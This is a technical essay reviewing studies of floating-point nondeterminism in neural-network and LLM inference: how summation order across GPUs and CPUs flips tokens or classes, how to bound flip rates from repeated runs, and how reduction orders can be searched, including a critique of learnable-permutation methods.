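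In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) compared an A100, an L40S and an H100, using three models and four sets of mathematics and science questions. For FP32 they used LayerCast, a method from Yuan and colleagues that stores weights in BF16 but calculates in FP32. They also had to remove a cause of divergence unrelated to rounding. One model's prompt template inserts the current date, so runs on different days received different prompts, and up to 37.6 per cent of problems appeared to diverge between GPUs as a result.

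Zhu and colleagues counted changed final answers instead of changed texts. They asked their five models 4,500 medical, legal and financial questions on an A100, an H100 and an AMD MI300X, and compared each answer with the FP32 answer from an H100.

| Study | Counted as a change | BF16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues (one model, one benchmark) | Any token | over 90% | 2.2% |
| Cooper and colleagues | Any token | 31–100% | 0–0.51% |
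| Zhu and colleagues | Final answer | 8.0–16.5% | 0–0.01% |

The BF16 figures from Zhu and colleagues combine two effects, because the reference uses a different number format and, for two of the three GPUs, different hardware. They therefore don't measure how often two BF16 machines would give different results. The FP32 figures come closer to isolating the effect of summation order, because those runs use the same format as the reference.

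Zhu and colleagues tested models with weights compressed to four bits on 1,273 medical exam questions. Between 4.4 and 14.5 per cent of answers differed from those of the same compressed model run in FP32. Accuracy changed by at most 1.4 percentage points, so most of the flips either cancelled out or replaced one wrong answer with another. In a separate test, the researchers ran the uncompressed models on 200 of these questions at various levels of precision. Many of the flipped answers they inspected came from questions on which the output went back and forth between options or never reached a conclusion. That test also counted a flip when the scoring program could read the reference answer but not the new one.

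Benchmark scores can vary much more on small test sets. Yuan and colleagues tested a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, in 12 configurations on AIME'24, a mathematics competition. In BF16, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points. They describe this in their abstract as "up to 9% variation", but with 12 scores and this standard deviation, the gap between the best and worst scores must be at least 17 points. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, though, so each is worth 3.3 points. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was 1.04 points in BF16, 1.12 in FP16 and 0.12 in FP32.

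Yuan and colleagues also found that the probability of the chosen token varied more with four GPUs than with two, more with small batches than large ones, and slightly more on the A100 than on the L40S. They suggest causes for each pattern but did not test them. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batch size had almost no effect on the typical change in margin, which differed by only 3 per cent between batches of 2 and 64. In their BF16 tests, more than half of the margins changed when a 256-token text joined a batch of 8, 16 or 32, but surprisingly, none changed when the text had 512 tokens.

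### Margins compared with shifts

Cooper and colleagues tested the flip condition by measuring the margin at 2.6 million positions and how much it differed between GPUs. They compared positions only up to the first changed token, because the texts differ after that.

The median margin was between 4 and 19 nats, depending on the model, so rounding would not change a typical token. About 1 per cent of positions had a margin below 0.1 nats, and about one in 10,000 had a margin below 0.001 nats. For small x, the share with a margin below x was close to ρx, with ρ between 0.06 and 0.17 per nat. The median shift between GPUs was 0.063 nats in BF16. In FP32 it was 0.000018 nats between the A100 and the L40S, and 0.000036 nats when one of the GPUs was the H100.

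At the first changed token, the median margin in BF16 was 0.125 nats, about twice the median shift at all positions. This is consistent with the flip condition, because flips occur where the shift is unusually large relative to the margin. The exact values partly reflect the spacing of BF16 numbers, which is 0.0625 between 8 and 16 and 0.125 between 16 and 32. A typical flip therefore involves a margin of one or two steps. In FP32, the median margin at the first changed token was between 0.000011 and 0.000074 nats.

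These measurements also give a rough flip rate. A shift larger than the margin causes a flip only if it favours the rival, which Cooper and colleagues assume happens half the time. Writing g for the margin and Δ for the shift, and treating them as independent, they estimate the chance of a flip per token as

p = ½ E[P(g < |Δ|)],

where E is the average over the observed shifts. With ρ = 0.1 and a shift of 0.063, p is about 0.3 per cent, which makes a flip within 1,000 tokens about 96 per cent likely. With the smaller FP32 shift, the chance over the same length is about 0.1 per cent. Cooper and colleagues applied the full formula to 18 combinations of model, benchmark and method in which they had seen divergence. The median ratio of predicted to measured divergence was 1.5, so the estimate is reasonable but tends to be too high.

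Because the share of small margins is proportional to x, making the shifts ten times smaller makes flips about ten times rarer, but never impossible. The results of Zhu and colleagues for Qwen3-14B fit this proportional rule better than the "divergence threshold" they describe, below which the margin absorbs the error. Between two versions of their method, the typical error in the last hidden vector fell about tenfold, and the share of flipped answers fell thirteenfold, from 0.92 to 0.07 per cent. No single threshold fits a large set of predictions because each prediction's threshold is its own margin, and the set has margins of every size.

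Cooper and colleagues traced one changed token to its source. They had fixed the summation order in all linear layers but not in attention, and only one token changed among 381,426 positions in a set of school mathematics problems. The first difference appeared in the attention output of the first layer, where the H100 differed from the A100 and L40S by about 6 × 10⁻⁸. At the token that changed, the two leading logits were 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ nats apart on the A100 and L40S but exactly tied on the H100. The program breaks ties by choosing the lower-numbered token, which was not the one the A100 and L40S chose. The final answer to the problem was the same on all three GPUs.

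### Correlated noise

A flip depends on the difference between the changes in two logits, so it matters whether those changes tend to go together. Yashwanth (2025), in *On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication*, first works out what would happen if they were independent. Suppose each logit receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The difference between two such changes has variance 2σ², so a rival that trails by g overtakes with probability

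P(flip) = Φ(−g / (σ√2)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

If the two changes have correlation r, the variance of their difference becomes 2σ²(1 − r), so flips become rarer as r increases. For a margin of 2σ, the flip probability is 7.9 per cent with independent noise, 0.2 per cent with r = 0.75, and 12 per cent with r = −0.5. Some correlation is likely in a real network, because all logits depend on the same final hidden vector. A difference in that vector changes two tokens' logits similarly if their weight vectors are similar.

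Yashwanth claims that correlated noise suppresses flips on GPUs. He multiplied random inputs by a random matrix to get 1,024 "logits", running each input first alone and then in a batch of 16. The independent-noise formula predicted about 136 flips in 10,000 trials in BF16 and 17 in FP16, but he observed none.

The missing flips show that the formula failed in this experiment, but not that correlation was the reason. Yashwanth's evidence for correlation is the covariance matrix of the noise, whose off-diagonal entries describe how pairs of logits vary together. These entries made up 9 per cent of the matrix's total absolute size in BF16 and 47 per cent in FP16, and he takes any substantial share as a sign of correlation. But even independent noise almost always gives nonzero covariances in a finite sample. With 10,000 samples of independent Gaussian noise, an off-diagonal entry would average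 about 0.8 per cent of the size of a diagonal one. Each row has 1,023 off-diagonal entries, so they would make up about 89 per cent of the total, well above both measured shares. Noise that leaves most logits unchanged in most trials could produce such low shares, with or without correlation.

Exact ties between logits may explain why the formula predicts more flips than were observed. The formula gives every tie a 50 per cent chance of flipping, but if neither logit changes, the program applies the same tie rule and picks the same class again. The predicted rate is 8 times higher in BF16 than in FP16, which matches the ratio of the formats' spacings, while σ is only 2.2 times larger. I would expect this pattern if most of the predicted flips came from ties. Counting the ties in the original data would test this explanation.

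The experiment also used a single multiplication with identical inputs, so it left out shared differences in the hidden vector, the most likely source of correlation in a trained network. It is weak evidence either way. Cooper and colleagues didn't need to assume anything about correlation between logits, because they directly measured the shift in the difference between them.

### Training for wider margins

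Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tried to prevent flips by training a model to have fewer small margins. They added a penalty to the usual training loss:

loss = usual loss + λ × max(0, m − g).

Here g is the model's margin, m is a target and λ sets the weight of the penalty, which is zero once the margin reaches m. They set m to twice Q, the 99.9th percentile of the measured change in margin, because the leading logit could fall by Q while the runner-up rises by Q. But Q already measures the change in the difference between the two logits, so a margin above Q would be enough. Still, twice Q gave the best trade-off among the five targets they tried on one model.

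They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on school mathematics problems with and without the penalty, then compared its answers to 256 questions at batch sizes of 1 and 32. With the penalty, flips fell from 197 to 128, and the share of answers that diverged fell from 53.8 to 38.1 per cent. Accuracy on the full test set also fell, from 35.9 to 33.1 per cent. The benefit didn't carry over to programming problems, where slightly more answers diverged than before.

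The remaining flips occurred at margins as large as before. The median margin at a flip was 0.125 both with and without the penalty. The largest was 0.5 without the penalty, and 0.625, 0.875 and 0.625 with it at three increasing values of m. These maxima don't show that the penalty made the worst case worse, since each depends on a single token among about 30,000.

How often flips occur depends on how many positions have a margin smaller than the shift at that position. The penalty moves some positions out of this range, so flips become rarer, but a single remaining position with a small margin can still flip. The worst case, meaning the largest margin at which a flip can occur, depends on the largest shift that a change of order can produce. The penalty doesn't directly reduce that shift, and Q was 0.75 both before and after training.

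The worst case depends on the weights as well as the hardware, because the weights determine how much a rounding difference grows before it reaches the logits. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty therefore slightly overstate the hardware's role when they conclude that it determines the worst case. Training could in principle reduce this growth, but it would need a loss that penalises large shifts as well as small margins.

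## Estimating the worst case from repeated runs and many machines

The most direct way to find out how far summation order can change an output is to run the network many times and compare the results. A tester fixes the weights and input, repeats the run on one machine, then repeats it on other machines and with other library versions, batch sizes and GPU counts. The sampled estimate is the largest difference in the logits between any two of these runs. The tester also counts the runs in which the predicted class changed.

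The logits are worth recording even if the class never changes, because the size of their differences between runs, compared with the margin, indicates how close the class came to changing. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026), a study of image generators, cites earlier work by the same researchers in which a language model's token probabilities differed between runs that produced the same text.

### Runs without a flip

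Suppose each run has the same probability p of a flip and the runs are independent. The chance that N runs contain no flip is (1 − p)^N. The 95 per cent upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/N ≈ 3/N.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this formula to surgeons who report a series of more than 30 operations without complications.

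After 10,000 runs without a flip, the upper limit on the flip rate is 3 in 10,000. A service that processes the same input a million times could still produce 300 flips. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes three million runs without a flip.

The same reasoning applies to the size of the difference. If N further runs are compared with one reference run, then with 95 per cent confidence, at most about 3/N of all later runs will differ from the reference by more than the largest difference measured so far. The formula doesn't limit how much larger those differences can be. In the earlier program that adds 1000, 4, 4 and −1000 in order of arrival, if all 12 possible orders are equally likely, five runs will miss the two worst orders 40 per cent of the time.

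Every input has its own margin and therefore its own flip rate, so 10,000 runs on one picture can't be used to bound the flip rate of another. Running 10,000 pictures twice each gives an estimate of the average flip rate, which can be very low even if a few pictures flip in half of all runs.

### Which machine states the runs cover

O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a statistics textbook, notes that the formula requires independent events with a constant probability. Runs in quick succession on one GPU may not meet either requirement, because they share a temperature, clock speed and background load. The flip rate may change if another job later starts on the GPU, so the limit applies only to the mix of conditions tested.

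This problem is especially awkward with language-model servers. *DiFR* (2025), a paper on verifying a provider's outputs, points out that the summation order can change with the server's load. Ten thousand requests sent one at a time to an idle server may each run in a batch of one and give results identical to the last bit, even though the server would use a different order at a busier time.

Repeated runs on one machine can't reveal cross-platform variation. In the four-term example, one program used a fixed order and always returned 4. A second machine that adds 1000 and −1000 first always returns 8. With a threshold of 5, the first machine always outputs "no" and the second always outputs "yes", so each has a true flip rate of zero even though their outputs differ.

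Real GPUs can behave the same way. Cooper and colleagues write that a single device typically guarantees repeatable results, but that nothing makes two GPU architectures select the same kernel. According to Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra, NVIDIA states in its documentation for cuDNN, a library of neural-network operations, that no routine guarantees bit-identical results across architectures.

For variation between machines, N is therefore the number of machines, not runs. Ten thousand runs on each of three GPUs give a sample of three. Sixty machines without a disagreement would give an upper limit of 5 per cent on the rate of disagreement, but only if the tester drew them at random from the machines that will run the network. The same caution applies to a tolerance calibrated on a handful of GPUs.

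### A classifier with 1,000 terms

To test how much of the possible variation repeated runs capture, Shanmugavelu and colleagues compared real runs with summation orders they constructed themselves in a 2025 study. Their linear classifier picks one class if the dot product n̂ · x is at least b, and the other otherwise. They set b to 0 and used 1,000-dimensional inputs drawn from a normal distribution and placed exactly on the decision boundary. The correct dot product was therefore zero, and any other result was a rounding error.

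A sum of 1,000 terms has far too many orders to try, so they chose the vector

n̂ = (999, −1, −1, …, −1) / √(1000 × 999)

to reduce the number of permutations from 1,000! to 1,000. The idea is easier to see in four dimensions with an input of four ones. The products are then proportional to 3, −1, −1 and −1. Swapping two of the −1s changes nothing, so only the position of the 3 matters, and there are four sequences to try instead of 24.

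They computed the dot product in each of the 1,000 summation orders, then ran the same input 1,000 times on an H100 GPU in FP64. In a second test, they moved the input away from the boundary in steps of 10⁻¹² and recorded the distance at which the flips stopped.

| | 1,000 constructed orders | 1,000 real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Range of the dot product | about ±3 × 10⁻⁹ | about ±0.9 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Step at which flips stopped | 2,400 | 700 |

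The results of the two tests fit the flip condition. If each step moves the dot product by 10⁻¹², then step 2,400 is 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ from the boundary and step 700 is 0.7 × 10⁻⁹ away. Each distance is slightly smaller than the largest shift in the corresponding range. No real run flipped an input between steps 700 and 2,400, but some of the constructed orders did.

Chance could explain part of the gap. If 1,000 runs produce no flip, the upper limit on the flip rate is still 0.3 per cent. Shanmugavelu and colleagues note that a misclassification may occur only once in a thousand runs, and 1,000 runs would have a 37 per cent chance of missing a flip that rare.

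The other possible explanation is that the H100 can't produce the orders responsible for the wider range. Shanmugavelu and colleagues acknowledge this when they write that repeated runs may be insufficient "assuming all possible permutations may be explored at runtime". If the hardware never uses those orders, the real runs give the more relevant estimate, and the constructed orders exaggerate the risk. But they also report that a suitable matrix multiplication running on the same GPU could flip inputs that ordinary runs had left unchanged, which is some evidence against this explanation for at least part of the gap.

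The constructed orders may also miss the worst case. The 999 smaller products are interchangeable only if they are equal, but inputs from a normal distribution make them all different, so swapping two of them can change how a partial sum rounds. The 1,000 orders are therefore a tiny fraction of the possible ones, and ±3 × 10⁻⁹ is only the widest range among the orders tried. The enumeration doesn't establish Shanmugavelu and colleagues' conclusion that no order can flip an input at step 2,400.

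The absolute numbers are also hard to interpret, because Shanmugavelu and colleagues don't give the standard deviation of their inputs. If that were 1, the absolute values of the products would add up to about 0.8. Each of the 999 additions could then contribute a rounding error of at most 0.8 × 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶, so no summation order could produce an error above about 10⁻¹³. The reported range is some 30,000 times wider, so either the inputs were much larger or part of the calculation used a lower precision. The ratio between the two ranges, roughly three to one, is more informative than the ranges themselves. The researchers report similar behaviour in FP16 and FP32, with wider ranges.

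### Repeating PyTorch operations

The same group had already measured run-to-run variation in PyTorch, a widely used neural-network library, in *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*. This 2024 study looked at operations that PyTorch's developers list as nondeterministic. The researchers varied the settings of each operation, such as the input size, over 10,000 runs on an H100. They compared two output arrays A and B, each with D elements, using the average relative difference

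V = (1/D) Σ |Aᵢ − Bᵢ| / |Aᵢ|.

Nine operations varied. The largest V was 5.0 × 10⁻⁶, for index_add, which adds values into chosen positions of an array. The smallest of the nine operations' maximum V values was 0.5 × 10⁻⁶, for a running total. Since V is an average, an individual element may have changed by much more.

Six of the nine operations repeated exactly in at least one setting and varied in another, so testing an operation with one array shape doesn't show that it will repeat exactly with others. Input size was the main factor, since the summation order has more chances to change with a larger input. The official list was also an unreliable guide to what needed testing. Most of the operations on it showed no variation, and PyTorch returned an error when the researchers requested a deterministic version of one that did vary.

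The study suggests that whether a tester can fit a normal distribution to the observed differences and use it to predict rarer, larger ones may depend on how the program adds the numbers. The researchers summed lists of a million FP64 numbers on several GPUs. The differences approached a normal distribution when each block first added its own numbers in a fixed order and the program used atomic addition only to combine the partial sums, but not when it added every number atomically on NVIDIA GPUs. The researchers could not explain the second result because NVIDIA doesn't publish how its scheduler works.

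Yashwanth wrote in 2025 that nobody had validated the assumption of independent Gaussian noise on real GPU execution, but the 2024 study had tested the Gaussian part for plain sums, with this mixed result. Even a good fit can't give the worst case, because a normal distribution has no largest value, while a finite set of summation orders has a largest difference. The fit also depends mostly on common differences and very little on rare ones.

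The largest relative difference also grew with the length of the sum. For numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 10, it grew in proportion to the square root of the number of terms, so a list 100 times as long gave a difference about ten times as large. It grew faster for numbers from a normal distribution, which can be positive or negative. A sampled estimate from a small layer may therefore be too low for a large one.

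The researchers then tested a whole network. They trained a two-layer version of GraphSAGE, a graph neural network, on Cora, a dataset of 2,708 scientific papers linked by citations. The only nondeterministic operation was index_add, which they could switch on separately for training and for inference (running the trained network).

| Training | Inference | Average relative difference | Share of output numbers that changed |
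|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Deterministic | 0 | 0 |
| Deterministic | Nondeterministic | 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 12% |
| Nondeterministic | Deterministic | 4.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 16% |
| Nondeterministic | Nondeterministic | 5.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 21% |

Only the second row isolates variation at inference with fixed weights. Nondeterministic training gave all 1,000 models different weights, so the last two rows combine the effects of summation order and different weights. The study didn't count changed classes. Shanmugavelu and colleagues examined these changes in 2025, with 10,000 runs of each graph network.

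### Seventy-five platforms

The most extensive survey of different machines is *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks* (Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme, 2023). The researchers ran the same version of TensorFlow on 64 CPU platforms and 11 GPU platforms, some in their own laboratory and the rest rented from Google and Amazon. They tested three image classifiers with three images each and grouped the platforms whose outputs were identical to the last bit.

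Each of the 64 CPU platforms gave the same output on every run, but together they produced three different outputs for the smallest network and 16 for each of the larger two. Repeated runs on only one of these machines would not have revealed these differences.

Schlögl and colleagues list every platform in their supplementary material. The table gives the groups for ResNet-18, a network with 11 million parameters. Cells with the same number represent identical outputs.

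| Processor generation | 2 cores | 4 cores | 8 cores | 16 cores | 32 cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD Rome, Milan | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Intel Sandy Bridge, Ivy Bridge | 5 | 9 | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| Intel Haswell, Broadwell | 6 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 16 |
| Intel Skylake | 7 | 11 | 14 | 16 | 16 |
| Intel Ice Lake | 8 | 11 | 14 | 16 | 16 |

The rows differ because the processors support different vector instructions. For instance, Haswell introduced 256-bit vector instructions that Ivy Bridge lacks, and Skylake added 512-bit ones. Some rows merge as the number of cores grows because, according to Schlögl and colleagues, each core's share of the work becomes too small for the widest instructions, so newer processors use the same summation order as older ones.

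They summarise this by saying that deviations disappear with more cores, but that is true only between machines with the same number of cores. Each doubling of the core count from two to 16 changed the output on every processor in the table. Testing only two-core machines would have found five of the 16 outputs.

In a separate test on two-core machines, the researchers replaced the weights and inputs of one layer of the network with various random numbers, and the machines fell into the same groups every time. Surveying machines may therefore take less work if you first sort them into groups using random inputs, then measure the logits on one machine from each group. A few inputs may not separate all the groups, though. With the largest network, two 16-core Skylake machines gave identical outputs for two of the three images but different outputs for the third.

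Outputs differed between GPUs and between runs on the same GPU. Of the 99 combinations of GPU, network and image, 39 gave outputs that varied between runs. The V100's outputs varied in all nine of its combinations, and the GTX 1650's in none. Two T4 cards, one at Google and one at Amazon, gave varying outputs in different combinations.

The cause was the choice of convolution algorithm. Just before the first inference in a session, TensorFlow times each available algorithm once on random data and picks the fastest for each layer. A brief delay can change which one it picks. In 33 separate sessions on a P100, Schlögl and colleagues saw six different sequences of algorithms and four different outputs. When they controlled for this choice and the other causes they had identified, the variation disappeared, so atomic addition wasn't responsible.

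If the algorithm stays the same for the rest of a session, 10,000 repeats within one session sample the algorithm choice only once. Each repeat needs a new session, as in the P100 test. Even then, an output that never appeared in 33 sessions could have a probability of up to about 9 per cent.

A difference between two GPUs is also an estimate of several combined effects, of which summation order is only one. One algorithm, Winograd convolution, transforms the inputs and filters to save multiplications, so it changes the numbers being added as well as their order. When Schlögl and colleagues compared a GTX 1650 with an RTX 2070, the outputs stayed identical while the two GPUs used different versions of ordinary matrix multiplication, but differed once one GPU switched to Winograd. The design of the matrix units, which *Hawkeye* counts as a separate source of differences, can also contribute.

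Schlögl and colleagues measured differences by counting how many leading fraction bits agreed, and took the lowest count in the whole output. This count fell to zero in a test with very large convolutions. Nearly equal numbers can also have a count of zero, so they are wrong to interpret this as a difference of at least a factor of two. For example, 1.5 begins 1.100 in binary and 1.4999999 begins 1.011, so even their first fraction bits disagree, although the numbers differ by only 10⁻⁷. Such a pair is likely to turn up somewhere among many output numbers. A worst-case estimate needs the numerical difference between the logits, which can be compared directly with the margin.

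According to the study, labels rarely changed for ordinary images, but nine combinations of network and image are too few to estimate a rate. In a conference talk, Schlögl and colleagues gave an example of how small the differences usually are. Two Intel processors labelled a picture "shirt" with a confidence of 0.98742348, and an AMD processor gave the same label with 0.98742346. They also showed a picture they found by searching close to the decision boundary. The Intel processors labelled it "shirt" with a confidence of 0.50000011, while the AMD processor labelled it "coat" with 0.49999996.

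The 2023 study kept the software version fixed and ran nothing else on the machines. Later researchers, such as Yuan and colleagues and Cankaya, varied some of these conditions and mostly studied language models. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra got identical outputs from their Raspberry Pi boards, which shows that different processors don't always produce different results. The number of distinct outputs in a survey therefore depends heavily on which machines and kernels the tester includes.

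## Searching over reduction orders

Repeated runs cover only the reduction orders a machine happens to use. In a search, the tester picks the orders, applies each one to the same weights and input, and keeps the one that shifts the logits most or changes the class. The largest difference found is a searched estimate of the worst case.

A program can try every order of a very short sum. At a billion sums per second, it would take about 11 minutes to try every order of adding 15 terms one at a time. Twenty terms would take 39 years, or roughly 260,000 years if the search included summation trees of every shape. A network contains many sums, often of hundreds or thousands of terms, and if their orders vary independently, the numbers of orders multiply. Any practical search of a network covers only a tiny fraction of the possible orders, so its value depends on how it selects them.

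### Finding the best order is hard

Kao and Wang (1999), in *Linear-Time Approximation Algorithms for Computing Numerical Summation with Provably Small Errors*, studied the opposite problem of finding the most accurate order. They use the same approximation as Hallman and Ipsen, in which each exact partial sum s adds an error of at most u times its size. The total error is then at most

u × (|s₂| + |s₃| + … + |sₙ|).

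They call the part in brackets the cost of the tree, and the best tree is the one with the lowest cost.

If all the terms have the same sign, the best tree is easy to find. The program repeatedly replaces the two smallest numbers with their sum, as in Huffman coding. Kao and Wang proved that the problem is NP-hard when the signs are mixed, so no known algorithm is guaranteed to solve it in time that grows only as a power of n.

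Their proof uses one member of this family, a puzzle about dividing 3m positive integers into m groups of three with equal totals. They first add the same large constant to every integer, which doesn't affect whether a solution exists. Call the enlarged integers a and the total that each group must reach L. They then extend the list with m copies of a negative number −H and m copies of a small positive number h, where H = L + h. In a cheapest tree, each −H joins three of the integers in the order

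((a₁ + a₂) − H) + a₃.

The three partial sums have sizes a₁ + a₂, H − a₁ − a₂ and H − a₁ − a₂ − a₃, which add up to 2H − (a₁ + a₂ + a₃). Over all m groups, the sizes total m(H + h) for any grouping. If every group sums to L, each one ends at −h, a copy of h cancels it exactly, and the remaining additions add nothing to the total. If no such division exists, some partial sum is left over and the total is higher. An algorithm that always found the tree with the smallest total would therefore solve the puzzle.

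Kao and Wang's theorem is about the best order, but a worst-case estimate needs the worst one, which can be easier to find. When all the terms are positive, each term contributes to the error bound once for every addition between it and the total, so the bound is largest when the terms are added one at a time, starting with the largest. The theorem doesn't establish how hard it is to find the worst order when the terms have mixed signs.

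The cost also gives only an upper bound on the error. The actual error depends on where each partial sum falls between two representable numbers. Four of the summation trees for 1000, 4, 4 and −1000, in three-digit decimal arithmetic, show how much the bound and the actual error can differ.

| Order | Cost | Largest error the cost allows | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ((1000 + 4) + 4′) − 1000 | 2,020 | 10.1 | 8 |
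| ((4 − 1000) + 4′) + 1000 | 1,996 | 10.0 | 0 |
| ((4 + 4′) + 1000) − 1000 | 1,024 | 5.1 | 2 |
| ((1000 − 1000) + 4) + 4′ | 12 | 0.06 | 0 |

The tree in the second row has almost the highest cost and no error. A tester can use the cost to choose which orders to try, but still has to compute the sum in each one.

### Random, sorted and swapped orders

The simplest search is to shuffle the terms and add them one at a time, as *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* does in its model of atomic sums. Shuffling works without knowing anything about the terms, but it rarely produces an order whose rounding error is close to the worst case.

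Suppose a program adds 1,000 numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In a random order, positive and negative numbers largely cancel, and the running total typically peaks at around 40. If the program adds all the positive numbers first, the total climbs to about 400. Rounding errors grow with the partial sums, so the second order can easily produce errors ten times larger. If 500 of the numbers are positive and 500 are negative, a random shuffle has about a one in 10²⁹⁹ chance of putting every positive number first.

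Adding the four terms above from highest to lowest gives 0, so sorting finds the worst total of all 15 trees in a single attempt. Adding them from lowest to highest gives exactly 8, so it makes sense to try several sorted orders, especially since only errors in one direction can flip a prediction.

A local search improves on any starting order by making small changes and keeping those that increase the error. One suitable change comes from Kao and Wang's proofs. They exchange a branch of the tree with the sibling of its parent, which alters only one of the exact partial sums. Two such swaps lead from an exact order to the worst one:

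- ((1000 − 1000) + 4) + 4′ gives 8.
- ((1000 + 4) − 1000) + 4′ gives 4.
- ((1000 + 4) + 4′) − 1000 gives 0.

These swaps can also change the grouping, so a local search can reach trees of every shape. The search can get stuck at an order that no single swap makes worse, even though a very different order is worse. The usual remedy is to restart the search from several random or sorted orders.

### Learning a permutation

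Shanmugavelu and colleagues proposed a more ambitious search in 2025. It adapts adversarial attacks, which make small changes to an input in the direction that most increases a classifier's loss (a measure of how wrong its prediction is). Their method keeps the input and weights fixed and optimises the order in which numbers are added. They call the result a learnable permutation.

The tester identifies the operations whose order can vary, using the documentation or a tool that scans the code, and inserts a permutation matrix P before each of these sums. P is a square grid of zeros and ones with a single 1 in every row and column. Suppose S lists the terms (1000, 4, 4, −1000). If the second row of P has its 1 in the fourth column, −1000 moves to second place. With 1000 still first and the two fours last, PS is (1000, −1000, 4, 4), and adding from left to right gives 8 instead of 0.

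For output i of a linear layer, S_i is the list of products of inputs and weights, and the output without its bias is

y_i = Σ_j (P S_i)_j.

This formula uses the same P for all the outputs of a layer. But on hardware with atomic additions, different outputs could have different summation orders in the same run.

Gradient methods need a quantity that they can change gradually, and nothing lies halfway between two permutations. Shanmugavelu and colleagues therefore replace P during the search with a matrix M of fractions, using a technique called Gumbel-Softmax. In its usual form, each entry starts from an adjustable score a_jk for putting term k in place j, and the program computes

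m_jk = exp((a_jk + g_jk)/T) / Σ_l exp((a_jl + g_jl)/T).

The g are random numbers from a Gumbel distribution, which make the search try different matrices. Lowering the temperature T pushes the entries of M towards 0 and 1. Every row of M adds up to 1, so each place receives a weighted average of the terms, which may be just one term.

The columns of M need not add up to 1, and when they don't, M uses some terms more than once and others less than once. *AutoShuffleNet* (2020) gives the stricter and more common relaxation, a doubly stochastic matrix, which has no negative entries and whose rows and columns all add up to 1. Programs often approximate one with Sinkhorn's method, which rescales the rows and columns in turn. *End-to-end permutation learning with Hungarian algorithm* warns that for some matrices the method can fail to converge for any chosen number of steps. Shanmugavelu and colleagues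 describe only a softmax but cite a paper on the Sinkhorn version, so they may have used either.

The optimiser then adjusts the scores to raise the loss. Formally, the problem is to

maximise L(f({P_i}, x), y) subject to P_iᵀP_i = I,

where f is the classifier, x the input, y the correct class and L the loss. The condition holds for every true permutation matrix.

At the end, the Hungarian algorithm turns M into a true permutation by picking one entry from each row and column with the largest possible total. For a matrix with rows (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.2, 0.7), it picks 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7, because picking the largest entry in each row would use the first column twice.

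The tester reruns the classifier with this permutation and records whether the class has changed. The rerun contains no blended terms, so any change is a real effect of the new order. If the class stays the same, a more damaging order may still exist. Shanmugavelu and colleagues call the method heuristic and say that it doesn't guarantee a misclassification, but they also call its results a worst-case bound. The results are only a lower bound, because the true worst case over all orders is at least as bad as the worst order found.

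### Does the gradient contain information about order?

The published equations suggest that the gradient steps may contribute little or nothing to the search. This analysis does not cover Shanmugavelu and colleagues' code, which could contain a step that the paper leaves out.

Put the relaxed matrix into the sum for one output. The result is

y = Σ_j Σ_k m_jk S_k = Σ_k c_k S_k,

where c_k is the total of column k. Changing m_jk by a small amount changes y by S_k times that amount, and the place j has no effect. The gradient therefore treats moving a term to the front of the sum and moving it to the back as equivalent, although this is the very difference that the search is supposed to exploit.

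If every column adds up to 1, then y is the sum of all the terms, whatever else M contains. The loss is therefore the same for every allowed matrix, and its slope is zero. Rounding makes the computed sum vary slightly, but the software that calculates gradients ignores this and takes the derivative of a + b with respect to a as 1, however the processor rounds the result. The computed gradient therefore contains only rounding noise from its own calculation.

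If the columns can have totals other than 1, the gradient is not zero, but following it can change how much each term counts instead of just the order. Suppose the correct answer for the four terms is "yes" because their sum, 8, exceeds a threshold of 5. Lowering the sum raises the loss, so the gradient steps shift weight in every row towards −1000. In the limit, all four rows select −1000 and the relaxed sum is −4000. The search has raised the loss by counting one term four times and dropping the other three, which no reordering can do. The Hungarian algorithm then extracts a permutation from four nearly identical rows, so the order depends on small differences left by the starting scores and the random noise.

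Computing the output with a true permutation, and only the gradient with the relaxed matrix, would not solve this. The loss would include the real rounding error, but the derivative with respect to m_jk would still not depend on j. The argument also applies to each layer of a deeper network, because in exact arithmetic a layer's output depends on M only through the column totals.

The linear classifier needs a separate check because Shanmugavelu and colleagues permute its two vectors before multiplying them, computing Pn̂ · Px. With a relaxed matrix M, this becomes n̂ᵀMᵀMx, which can vary even if every row and column of M sums to 1. For example, let n̂ = x = (1, −1) and let M have rows (1 − a, a) and (a, 1 − a). The result is 2(1 − 2a)². Both true permutations, a = 0 and a = 1, give 2, but an even blend, a = ½, gives 0. The gradient here measures how much the blending shrinks the vectors,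 and this shrinkage disappears once the Hungarian algorithm restores a true permutation.

Learned permutations work for problems in which the order matters even in exact arithmetic. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) use them for pruning, which removes weights from a network in a regular pattern. Reordering the weights changes which ones the pattern removes, so the loss depends on the permutation. They write that most earlier methods for this task relied on greedy or other heuristic searches because the number of permutations was too large.

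A search for rounding errors could get a usable gradient from the partial sums, because the running total after i places, s_i = Σ_{j≤i} Σ_k m_jk S_k, depends on which terms come early even without rounding. Raising the sum of the |s_i|, which is Kao and Wang's cost for a one-at-a-time order, would favour orders that allow large errors. The tester would still need to run these orders, because an order with a large sum of |s_i| can still give an exact result.

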